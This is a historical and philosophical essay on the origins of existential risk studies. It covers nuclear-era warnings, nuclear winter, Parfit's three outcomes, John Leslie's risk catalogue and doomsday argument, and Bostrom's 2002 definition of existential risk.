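# The founding of existential risk studies at Oxford and Cambridge, and the thinkers who shaped it

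## What is existential risk studies, and what came before it?

Existential risk studies is the academic study of existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Possible causes include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and the loss of control over artificial intelligence. The event itself is called an existential catastrophe. A wider term, global catastrophic risk, covers any risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Four people did most of the early work: Bostrom, a Swede who made his career at Oxford; John Leslie, a philosopher in Canada; Martin Rees, the British cosmologist; and Richard Posner, an American federal judge. The field's first two centres were Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which ran from 2005 to 2024,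 and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which has existed since 2012.

### How extinction became thinkable

People told stories about the end of the world long before anyone thought that the species could die out. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by Beard and Torres (2024), cites the Mesopotamian flood myth, which may be the first story anyone wrote down. All but two humans drown in it. Nearly every religious account of the end likewise leaves humanity going on somehow, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or through a cycle of rebirth. Beard and Torres call the modern idea of extinction, as a total and irreversible end brought about by natural processes, a recent invention.

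Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who has worked with FHI, draws the contrast more sharply in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a write-up of a podcast interview. In an apocalypse, a god ends the world as a moral judgement, whereas extinction has no reason behind it and the rest of the universe carries on as before. Moynihan thinks the main obstacle to the idea of extinction, from Aristotle well into the eighteenth century, was the belief that value cannot disappear for good, because God or nature keeps the total constant. Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants, and on a view like that, the death of everyone on Earth would be a local loss.

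Fossils did much to undermine this picture. Medieval scholars took them for jokes of nature, stones that happened to look like animals. Later naturalists accepted that fossils were the remains of organisms, but some matched no known species. The English naturalist John Ray supposed that these creatures still lived in some unexplored region. The French zoologist Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) made that explanation very hard to accept. He showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons, which explorers would have been unlikely to overlook because of their size. Until then, as Beard and Torres recount, scientists had largely denied that a species could go extinct. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) then undermined the belief that humans were exempt, because if they are one species among others, they could go extinct as the mammoth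 did. Religious accounts of the end of the world lost influence more slowly, and Beard and Torres put the start of a properly secular age as late as the 1960s.

Novelists and poets took up human extinction before scientists did. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published *The Last Man*, about a humanity dwindling through infertility, in 1805. Lord Byron imagined a lifeless Earth in his poem "Darkness" (1816), and in Mary Shelley's own *The Last Man* (1826) everyone but the narrator dies, mostly of plague. Samuel Butler wrote of self-improving machines causing human extinction in 1863. These writers lacked a cause of extinction that scientists would accept. Physicists of the 1850s had the second law of thermodynamics, under which the sun and stars eventually run down, but that gave nobody a reason to act. Scientists did not agree on anything that could kill everyone sooner until the second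 half of the twentieth century. The lack of an accepted cause is the last of the four reasons Beard and Torres give for why the idea came so late. It is probably the one that mattered most for the field, since agreement on a cause brought in people with laboratories and access to governments.

### The scientists and the bomb

The first such worry arose inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, where some scientists asked whether a nuclear test might ignite the Earth's atmosphere. They soon dismissed the possibility, but their concern about the weapon itself lasted longer. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes how project scientists who had stayed in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose first issue appeared four months after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The founders believed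 that governments would act responsibly only under public pressure, and that the public needed to be educated. In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to one of the project's scientists, drew the Doomsday Clock for the magazine's cover, with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the editor moved the hands to three minutes, according to Beard and Bronson, or five, according to Beard and Torres. They reached two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both exploded hydrogen bombs.

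The philosopher Bertrand Russell took the argument to a far larger audience. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* traces the effort to "Man's Peril", a talk he gave on BBC radio on 23 December 1954. By the end of that winter he wanted an authoritative statement from scientists, and on 9 July 1955 he presented one to reporters in London. Albert Einstein had endorsed it in one of his last public acts, according to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), and eleven people signed it in all.

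The reasoning in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), in Pugwash's text, resembles that of the later field. It separates disasters that humanity can recover from and disasters that it can't, and it treats an unproven possibility as sufficient reason to act. The signatories counted the loss of London, New York and Moscow among the "minor disasters" of a hydrogen-bomb war, because the world might recover from it within a few centuries. But radioactive dust could drift down from the upper air over a far wider area, and the best authorities agreed that such a war "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". The signatories said only that experts thought this possible, that nobody could rule it out, and that the people who knew most were the gloomiest. They wanted to abolish war, and they admitted that this would limit national sovereignty.

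The Manifesto led to a conference of scientists in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, the first of a long series. The Pugwash Conferences kept scientists from both sides of the Cold War talking, and Beard and Bronson credit them with groundwork for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had started the conferences with Russell. Meanwhile, environmental scientists were warning of other dangers. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson named chemical contamination, along with nuclear war, as the central problem of the age. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*, which presented computer models in which the world economy reached its limits within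 a century.

### Dust, soot and darkness

The slow rain of radioactive dust described in the Manifesto later looked less likely to kill everybody than it had in 1955. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), the astronomer Carl Sagan explained that particles thrown into the stratosphere by large bombs take about a year to come down, and by then most of their radioactivity has decayed to much safer levels. Fallout from lower in the atmosphere arrives sooner and does more harm, and Sagan still expected it to kill a great many people.

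Research on the dinosaurs produced a stronger candidate. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had struck the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight, killing plants and starving the animals that depended on them. This contradicted the view, prevalent since about the 1850s, that global catastrophes do not occur and that apparent mass extinctions are only gaps in the fossil record. Most scientists accepted the proposal after 1990, when researchers identified the Chicxulub crater in Mexico as the likely site of the impact. Well before then, according to Beard and Torres, it had helped prompt research into whether a nuclear war could darken the sky in the same way.

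Paul Crutzen and John Birks had the original idea of nuclear winter in 1982, as Resources' *Thoughts on Nuclear Winter* records. Sagan and four colleagues then modelled it in a study known as TTAPS, after their initials. Burning cities produce huge quantities of black, oily smoke. The soot absorbs sunlight high in the air, which warms the atmosphere and leaves the ground beneath cold and dark. The warming also changes air circulation enough to carry fine particles across the equator within weeks, so countries far from the fighting would suffer too. The team ran several dozen scenarios, including a small attack on cities alone that used 0.8 percent of the explosive power in the world's strategic arsenals. Sagan put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, and the two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads.

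*Science* published the paper on 23 December 1983. Sagan had already announced the results that October in *Parade*, a popular magazine, as Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* counted some 600 people at the conference that followed. Forty biologists who assessed the TTAPS results concluded that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Resources reported a consensus that some version of nuclear winter would follow an attack, along with disagreement about the threshold, the duration and parts of the physics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* calls it debatable whether a nuclear winter could cause human extinction, and notes that there is essentially no way to find out without fighting a nuclear war. Nuclear winter was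 a respectable explanation of how humans could go extinct, but nobody could put a firm probability on it.

Two books from these years discussed human extinction for general readers. Isaac Asimov, a biochemist better known for his science fiction, published *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979. Beard and Bronson call it the first non-fiction book to classify and explore the entire range of possible existential catastrophes. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which began in *The New Yorker*, dealt only with nuclear war and the possibility that it would leave no survivors. Sagan complained that such books had been called "disreputable" and that some policymakers dismissed the whole subject as alarmist.

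### Counting the people who would never live

Sagan's article also contains a calculation that the field's founders inherited. Some commentators had argued that a war that kills everyone would be about ten times worse than one that kills several hundred million people. Sagan replied that this counts only those who die in the war. He assumed that the population would stay constant at a little under five billion, that people would live for about 100 years, and that humanity would last ten million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species. That gives 100,000 successive lifetimes with about five billion people in each, or 500 trillion people yet to come. By this measure, extinction is about a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions.

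Every figure here is a round guess, and Sagan offered the calculation only for those who wanted to measure extinction in numbers. He also had other measures in mind, including the loss of culture and science. The result depends mostly on the assumption that humanity has ten million years ahead of it. But even with only one million years, the ratio would still be around a hundred thousand, so the conclusion holds despite considerable error in the inputs. Doubt about whether to count people who never exist is a much more serious challenge to it.

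To make a decision about a possible loss, one needs to know how likely it is as well as how large. Gamblers can work out the chance of a flush in poker from the make-up of the deck, and insurers can count house fires, but there are no past human extinctions to count. The usual answer is to treat a probability as a degree of belief, a number that expresses how confident a person should be given the evidence. Hear This Idea traces this approach to Thomas Bayes, the English minister whose 1763 essay explained how to reason numerically about events without a run of earlier trials. One can then calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. On Sagan's figures, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 500 million lives. Very small probabilities can therefore dominate the calculation, although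 they are the ones people are worst placed to estimate.

Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He taught at Oxford, and Dancy (2020), in *Derek Parfit*, ranks him among the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time. Near the end of a 1984 book, in a passage that Coghlan quotes in full in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, Parfit compared three outcomes. The first is peace, the second is a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and the third is a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone can agree that each is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed that the difference between the second and the third is "very much greater", though he thought most people would pick the difference between the first and the second.

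In a world of five billion people, the first step kills 4.95 billion people and the second only 50 million more. Parfit's claim makes sense only if something besides the number of deaths matters, namely the future, which the survivors of the second outcome could still have but the third outcome rules out. Coghlan takes Parfit's main reason for valuing the future to be that moral philosophy has barely started and might make enormous progress. The New York Review of Books retells the argument in terms of the vast amount of happiness that would never come about. Parfit's text supports both readings, since he allowed for people who care about the sum of happiness and for people who care about the highest achievements in science, art and morality. One therefore need not be a utilitarian to accept the argument. Decades later, psychologists put the three outcomes to members of the public, and Warren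 (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, blamed gut feeling for keeping people from thinking about the long run.

The happiness version depends on total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest total of well-being, so that additional happy lives make the world better. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that extinction would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. Other utilitarians disagree. Jan Narveson held that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. If he is right, the absence of most of Sagan's 500 trillion would not count as a loss. Parfit also saw a problem with the total view, which he named the Repugnant Conclusion and discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the same book that contains the three outcomes. If extra lives always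 add value without limit, then some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people who all live superbly. Parfit looked for a theory that avoided this result without producing others just as bad, and said he had not found one. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, finds that philosophers still disagree about why extinction would be especially bad.

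Much of the later following for these arguments came from two movements, transhumanism and effective altruism. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits, for instance by living far longer or thinking far better. Its adherents formed a community in the late 1980s and the 1990s, largely over the internet. A transhumanist could consider it a great loss if humanity survived but never changed. Effective altruism, which began around 2009, uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Parfit's argument appealed to its supporters. Beckstead, Singer and Wage restated it using the example of the Toba eruption, a prehistoric volcanic disaster. If the eruption had wiped out early humans, they argued, the deaths at the time would have been trivial compared with the loss of the roughly 100 billion lives since.

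### What was missing in 1990

None of this work amounted to a field. The closest thing to a shared name was "omnicide", which the philosopher John Somerville used in naming the International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide, a society he founded in 1983. The word covered only killing by people, so it left out asteroids. No definition covered both extinction and a collapse from which survivors could never recover. The relevant papers were scattered across journals of atmospheric science, foreign policy and ethics, whose readers had little reason to look at one another's work. Philosophers who discussed future generations were often arguing about something else. McMahan (1986), for example, objected in a paper on nuclear deterrence that the slogan "better red than dead" ignores everyone who would come after the war.

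No university had a centre for studying the whole range of threats. Pugwash and the *Bulletin* grew out of alarm about nuclear weapons, and the Club of Rome worked on resources and growth. In 1990, a student who wanted to compare the danger from asteroids with the danger from warheads could start with Asimov's popular survey, published in 1979. Parfit's discussion of three outcomes took up about two pages at the end of a very long book. Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper.

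## How did John Leslie make human extinction a question for philosophy?

By 1990 the philosopher John Leslie had started to bring this scattered material together. He taught at the University of Guelph in Ontario and wrote mainly about cosmology and ethics. Bostrom (2002), in a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* on the doomsday argument, credits Leslie with the first clear statement of it in print, in 1989. According to this argument, our place in the order of human births makes early extinction likelier than other evidence suggests. Leslie returned to it in papers of 1990 and 1992. Leslie (1996), in *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*, then placed it alongside a survey of dangers and a chapter headed "Why Prolong Human History?". Routledge advertised the book as the first comprehensive survey, which overlooks Asimov's earlier work, though Asimov had not written as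 a philosopher.

### The catalogue of threats

Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, reproduced Leslie's list of risks in his review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996). The list opens with seven familiar risks: nuclear, biological and chemical war, the loss of the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect, pollution and disease. Leslie then listed natural and man-made dangers that people often overlook. The natural ones include volcanic eruptions, asteroids and comets, a nearby supernova, and an extreme ice age if the solar system passed through an interstellar cloud. The man-made ones include genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers, a new big bang in a laboratory, an unwillingness to rear children and, oddly, annihilation by extraterrestrials. Both lists end with an entry for "something-we-know-not-what".

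*The end is nigh* (Leslie 1996), an article that appeared a month before the book was due, sketched how several of these threats could kill everyone. A country that attacked its enemy with an engineered disease might vaccinate its own people first and then find that the vaccine failed. Warming might release methane from the land and the continental shelves. Methane is some 30 times as powerful a warmer as carbon dioxide, molecule for molecule, so this would cause more warming and release more methane. For natural disease, Leslie pointed to myxomatosis, which killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia, but did not wipe them out.

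One danger Leslie discussed comes from high-energy physics. Space may contain a field that is stable unless disturbed strongly enough, like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside. A sufficiently powerful particle accelerator could push the field into a lower-energy state, as a hard shove would send the ball into the valley. The changed region would then expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy the galaxy. Collisions between cosmic rays have never been energetic enough to do this, but Leslie reported that some physicists expected people to reach the necessary energies within two centuries. One reviewer, Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, thought it pretty clear that the danger was imaginary.

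Leslie thought the danger from tiny self-copying machines was two or three centuries away. He considered ordinary computers a nearer threat, because they helped control nuclear weapons and because people increasingly depended on information systems that might break down catastrophically. He noted that researchers in artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans in the coming century. Several suggested that it might then be good for computers to replace everybody, since computers could be happier and longer-lived as well as smarter.

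### Risks from philosophy

Leslie thought that the case for replacing humans with machines rested partly on bad philosophy. He wrote that it was far from clear that a computer, however clever, would ever be conscious. Without consciousness it would not have a life worth living, and a world containing only such machines would have no worthwhile lives in it.

Leslie gave mistakes of this kind their own heading in the catalogue, "risks from philosophy". Bracewell lists four entries under it. One covers threats associated with religions. Another is the pessimism of Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher who thought it would be better not to exist. Negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering, appears because the painless death of everyone would end all suffering. The last entry is the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which two parties each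 do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Leslie returned to the dilemma in the book's final chapter, along with the question of nuclear revenge.

In the article, Leslie counted two doctrines that he thought were common among his colleagues as a further threat to human survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". One was that ethics is just a way of reducing conflict between people, if there happen to be any. The other was that merely possible people can't have a right to be born, so nobody would be wronged if the loss of the ozone layer prevented future generations from existing.

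The doctrine that extinction is no loss could presumably help to cause extinction, by removing a reason to make sacrifices for survival. A government might have to restructure its economy to limit warming, or decide not to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Survival may even depend on decisions about having children. Leslie calculated that humanity would die out by 2400 if the whole world had Germany's birth rate.

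Reilly found the ethics the most valuable part of the book. By his account, Leslie argued mainly against John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* had dominated political philosophy since the 1970s and made fairness central. On Leslie's reading, fairness requires equal treatment but gives no particular reason to raise people's overall well-being. Nor does it imply that a large population is better than none, since nobody is treated unfairly on an empty planet. Leslie also opposed ethicists who argue that it would be better to have no population because any population will include some unhappy people. His own view was broadly utilitarian. He held that good lives have objective value and that a world containing them is better than one without them, even if it falls short of bliss.

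This puts him close to Parfit, who had also treated the lost future as the main reason why extinction would be so bad. Leslie added that denying this view is itself a hazard, but it is doubtful how much this achieves. A philosopher who thinks that only actual people matter can reply that a view may be dangerous and still be true, so Leslie still had to show that this one was false. The claim that it is dangerous also lacks evidence. It is hard to name a government whose neglect of a danger to the species came from moral philosophy, and many people who have never read any ethics are indifferent to the future.

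### How likely did he think it was?

Later writers usually quote Leslie as putting the risk of extinction within five centuries at 30%. In the passage that Bracewell quotes, Leslie felt inclined to say that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for that long was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". This wording makes 30% the lower end of the risk, and Bostrom accordingly reports Leslie's estimate as more than 30% in an article on the site of the think tank IEET.

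Bracewell was unimpressed by how Leslie had reached the number. After two chapters of detailed dangers and a good deal of probability theory, Leslie declined to combine the separate risks mathematically, on the grounds that the total could not exceed 100%. Bracewell pointed out that actuaries routinely combine risks of death by multiplying the chances of surviving each danger instead of adding up the chances of dying. For example, ten independent dangers of 3% each leave a 74% chance of escaping all of them. Bracewell was right about the method, but it requires a figure for every danger, and Leslie had no data to derive one for most of his list.

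His article gives a higher figure and explains it more fully. Leslie was at first inclined to put the risk at about 5%, which he called a "guesstimate" based on the dangers themselves. He then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument. Seven-eighths of that estimate therefore came from reasoning about birth order, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that reasoning is sound.

### The doomsday argument, step by step

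The argument began with the cosmologist Brandon Carter. In the early 1970s he formulated the anthropic principle, which is that observers can only find themselves in places and times that allow them to exist. About a decade later he saw that similar reasoning had an alarming consequence for the human future, but he kept fairly quiet about it. Leslie heard rumours of the idea from the physicist Frank Tipler and worked out his own version.

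Leslie liked to explain it with lotteries and urns. Reilly, who complained about how many of these examples there were, retells one. You have entered a lottery, and you think it 98% likely that there are 1,000 tickets in the urn and 2% likely that there are only ten. Your ticket then comes out among the first three. The chance of that was 30% with ten tickets and 0.3% with 1,000, so the result multiplies the odds in favour of the small lottery by 100, from 2:98 to 200:98. The small lottery is now 67% likely. This is an ordinary use of Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

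To apply this to humanity, suppose there are only two possible futures. In the short one, humans die out after 200 billion have lived. In the long one, they settle the galaxy, and the total reaches 200 trillion. After studying the risks from bombs, diseases and asteroids, you give the short future a probability of 1% and the long one 99%. You also know your birth rank, meaning your position in the order of all human births. It is roughly 60 billion, which is possible in either future.

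The controversial step comes next. You reason as though you were a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Bostrom calls the general form of this idea the self-sampling assumption. On that assumption, the chance of having your particular rank is one in 200 billion if the future is short, and one in 200 trillion if it is long. The first chance is 1,000 times the second, so Bayes's theorem gives:

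probability of the short future = (1% × 1,000) ÷ (1% × 1,000 + 99% × 1) = 1,000 ÷ 1,099 ≈ 91%

Leslie argued that we should be reluctant to think ourselves highly exceptional. Because of the population explosion, about one in ten of all humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity ends soon, our position is fairly ordinary, but if it fills the galaxy, we are among a tiny fraction at the very beginning. On this reasoning, a danger that looked remote becomes very likely, although nobody has learned anything new about bombs or asteroids.

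The argument raises the probability of a short future, but the final figure depends on the starting one. Bostrom's starting figure of 5% rises to 98%, while one in a million rises only to about one in a thousand. Leslie did not conclude that humanity was doomed, and he hoped that the argument would make people more careful. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* explains that any measure that lowers the initial risk also lowers the final one. If disarmament and better monitoring of asteroids cut the 1% in the example to 0.1%, the final figure would fall from 91% to 50%.

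Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, found his own version of the argument and published it in 1993. It required no estimate of the dangers. If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of its lifetime, and therefore that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was about eight years old, so his formula predicted that it would last between ten weeks and 312 years more. It came down twenty years after his visit. He took our species to be about 200,000 years old and concluded that it would probably last between 5,100 and 7.8 million years more.

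Bostrom considers Gott's version a mistake because it leaves out everything we know about a thing except its age. For example, someone who has a truck full of explosives and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not predict the monument's future from its age. We also know a good deal about threats to humanity. Leslie's version includes this knowledge in its starting probabilities, and most of the philosophical debate has been about his version.

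### Who counts as one of us?

Bostrom reports that he has met over a hundred objections to the argument, many of them inconsistent with one another. A popular one is that people in the past could have used it too. A Roman could have reasoned that he was unlikely to be living near the beginning of human history, and he would have been wrong to expect an early end. Leslie replied that the Roman did live early, but that this was an unlikely position to be in. Bostrom's *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* gives a similar answer about a Cro-Magnon. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not in the first tenth of humanity, nine out of ten will be right, so the method isn't defective just because the earliest people are wrong.

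A more serious difficulty is how to define what philosophers call the reference class, the group from which you are supposed to be a random draw. It might include only humans, or also their much-altered descendants, intelligent machines or beings on other planets. If our descendants turn into something outside the class, the argument implies only that this change will come fairly soon, and it could be a change for the better.

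Leslie doubted that much depended on the choice of class. He thought there was little chance, over the next few centuries, of transferring human thought to machines in a way that would make people call the machines human, so the class was clear enough for that period. Bostrom objects that many people who have thought seriously about such machines expect them sooner. Leslie also proposed that one may choose the class to suit the question. Someone who wants to know about the future of two-armed humans can count only them.

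Some of the classes this freedom allows give absurd results. One is the class of everyone born on the same day as you or later. You are one of its first members, so you ought to expect births to stop almost at once. Leslie answered this by adjusting the starting probabilities, an idea he credited to Carter. The chance that humanity would end in the week of your birth was minute, so it stays small even when multiplied by a large number.

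This works for that example, but not for another that Bostrom constructed. In it, people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA will exist for exactly as long as humanity does. If you start with a 25% chance that both end before 2100, the calculation gives one answer when the class is all humans and another when it is only the people who know about Crick and Watson. Leslie's adjustment can't remove the conflict, because the starting probability reflects the dangers, not the class, and so is 25% in both cases. I find no good reply to this in Leslie's work as Bostrom presents it, and it is the clearest sign that the argument is incomplete.

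### Counting possible people

The philosopher Dennis Dieks first discussed another objection, which the cosmologist Ken Olum has defended at length. Olum accepts the random draw but disagrees with the step before it. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) argues that you should start from the fact that you exist. On his view, a future with 1,000 times as many people gives you 1,000 times as many chances to exist, so you should weight each future by the number of people in it before making the draw. Bostrom calls this the self-indication assumption.

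In the example, the odds on the short future start at 1 to 99. Weighting by population takes them to 1 to 99,000. Your birth rank then multiplies them by 1,000, as before, which returns them to 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. The two steps cancel whatever numbers one chooses, because the long future loses at the second step exactly what it gained at the first. This leaves the ordinary estimate based on bombs, diseases and asteroids.

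Olum and Leslie disagree about the following case. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You see that your room is one of the first ten. Leslie and Bostrom say that before you saw the number, the chance of heads was one half, since the coin was fair. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so heads is now 99% likely. Olum says that your existence already made tails 100 times as likely as heads, and that seeing the room number brings the chance of heads back to one half.

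To decide between them, Olum imagines an experimenter with a large pool of volunteers. If she picks people at random after the toss, being picked is evidence of tails, and his answer is correct. If she had promised to include you whatever happened, being picked is no evidence, and Leslie's answer is correct. But she can't have promised this to everybody, since on heads she needs only ten people. Olum concludes that Leslie's reasoning treats each of us as someone God had to create. That seems a fair criticism, but it assumes that coming into existence resembles selection from a pool, which Leslie and Bostrom need not accept.

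Both positions have consequences that are hard to accept. Olum adapts one of Bostrom's examples to show what follows from the self-sampling assumption. In this version, astronomers find that a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. Humanity firmly resolves to colonise space if and only if the star explodes. An explosion would then make us exceptionally early humans, so the doomsday reasoning implies that it is unlikely. The resolution therefore appears to protect us from the explosion, even if the star has already exploded and its light has not yet reached us. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) examines similar cases, which seem to involve backward causation and psychic powers.

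The self-indication assumption favours theories on which more observers exist. If one theory of the cosmos implies a trillion times as many observers as its rival, the assumption gives it a trillion-to-one advantage before anyone makes an observation. Bostrom raised this as an objection, using a story about a presumptuous philosopher who tells physicists that their experiment is unnecessary. *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* finds the arguments for the assumption flawed or inconclusive and calls it an ad hoc hypothesis.

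Knowledge of other civilisations could also cancel the shift, as Bostrom accepts. Suppose the universe contains a million species that each number 200 billion individuals over their whole history, and a million that each number 200 trillion. Nearly everyone belongs to a large species, so you should expect to belong to one too. Finding that you are early in your own species then cancels that expectation and restores the ordinary estimate. This requires knowing the proportion of large species to small ones, which nobody does. Merely suspecting that aliens exist does not defeat the doomsday argument.

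Leslie conceded that the argument loses much of its force if the world is indeterministic, presumably because there would then be no fixed total of humans from which you could be drawn. Bostrom disagrees. But it may help explain why Leslie raised his own estimate only from 5% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by about 13, far less than the 1,000 in the example. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) calls the world probably indeterministic and still expects people who accept the weakened argument to revise their estimates of the threats. In a later article, *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct*, he admitted that the way to apply the principle was controversial, and drew the milder conclusion that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy can't be high.

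Bostrom defended the doomsday argument against most of its critics but still believed that it fails. In his view, the choice of reference class is always partly subjective, and one person may properly use different classes at different times. The argument depends on a particular choice, which a reasonable person can decline to make.

Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. *Noonday argument* (2023) still describes the doomsday argument as the most notorious of the arguments from typicality and discusses both of the assumptions that Bostrom named. Any solution has to block the inference that humanity will end early without blocking ordinary inferences in cosmology, where scientists often need to assume that their observations are fairly typical. Until someone finds one, the 91% is best read as the consequence of a disputed assumption and a poor guide to how worried anyone should be.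 Both sides need to start with an estimate of the actual dangers.

### What later writers kept

Leslie's lasting influence came from that estimate. Beard and Torres name him and Rees as the most notable contributors to the field's foundation before Bostrom's 2002 paper. They also describe how researchers continued to sort risks by primary cause, as Leslie had, to trace the path from each cause to a catastrophe and look for places to interrupt it. They call this the etiological approach and find it among the concerned scientists as well, so Leslie did not invent it, but he applied it to many dangers besides the bomb.

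*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) covers many of the risks Leslie discussed, including nuclear war, engineered disease, runaway warming and accidents in particle physics, but sorts them first by outcome. Bostrom left supernovae and falling fertility off his list of sudden extinctions because he thought them too unlikely to cause one. For the ethics of extinction, he referred readers to Leslie's fourth chapter. The doomsday argument had less influence on the field. Bostrom had studied it as closely as anyone except Leslie and thought it failed, so he had little reason to base the case for concern on it.

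Bostrom also largely dropped "risks from philosophy" as a category. He mentioned Schopenhauer only to say that if it were better not to exist, extinction would not count as a disaster. His definition assumed that existing is better, a view Leslie had spent a whole chapter defending.

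## What did Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper change?

Bostrom wrote *Existential Risks* while active in the transhumanist movement, and transhumanists were the first to discuss it. Ough (2025) describes his earlier life in *The Misfit Prodigy*. In 1989, as a Swedish teenager, Bostrom took a library book of German philosophy to a forest clearing and came away determined to spend his life studying. He left school to work through the syllabus at home, took a first degree in Gothenburg that included philosophy, mathematics and artificial intelligence, and then earned postgraduate degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. In the 1990s he joined the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists who thought that living beings ought to be able to resist decay indefinitely.

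In February 1998, while at the London School of Economics, Bostrom announced the creation of a World Transhumanist Association. He gave its aim in *Announcement* (Bostrom, 1998) as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". The association would also make the public aware of the risks, as well as the benefits, of the technologies transhumanists hoped to use.

The paper began as a talk Bostrom gave in April 2001 at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. The engineer Eric Drexler had helped to found the institute, a nanotechnology organisation. In a note on its website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom called the written version a "beefed-up" form of the talk. He hoped it might become a Foresight white paper and noted its particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. He had moved to Yale by then. On 12 May he announced the paper on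 a transhumanist mailing list and said he would give it again at a conference in Berlin. The peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published it in March 2002.

Bostrom may not have been the first to use the phrase "existential risk", but he defined it and built a theory around it. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase that spring in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, a message to the same list, apparently sent shortly before Bostrom announced the paper. In it, Yudkowsky complained about people who treat a 60% existential risk and a 20% one as identical disasters.

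### Scope, intensity and probability

Bostrom measured risks in three ways. Scope is the number of people at risk, intensity is how badly each of them would be off, and probability is the best current estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. He used scope and intensity to draw a grid with six cells:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
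| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of your car | Fatal car crash |

Bostrom called an outcome terminal if it irreversibly cripples people's chances of living the sort of life they aspire to, even if it kills no one. Examples include a life sentence for a prisoner or permanent enslavement for a people. His definition of existential risk therefore covers more than extinction. An existential risk is one that, if it came about, "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

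The definition leaves out some horrifying events. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as globally endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. He said the same of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, though it might be terminal for the cities bombed. Russell and his fellow signatories had made a similar distinction in 1955.

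The definition also covers all "Earth-originating intelligent life", not only humans. Humans could become something else, or perhaps be replaced by it, without an existential catastrophe, as long as their successors kept the potential. This suits a transhumanist, but it complicates one of Bostrom's own examples, because a machine that killed everyone would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. That outcome presumably still counts because of the lost potential, and Bostrom did list badly programmed machines under more than one heading.

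### A danger that turned out not to exist

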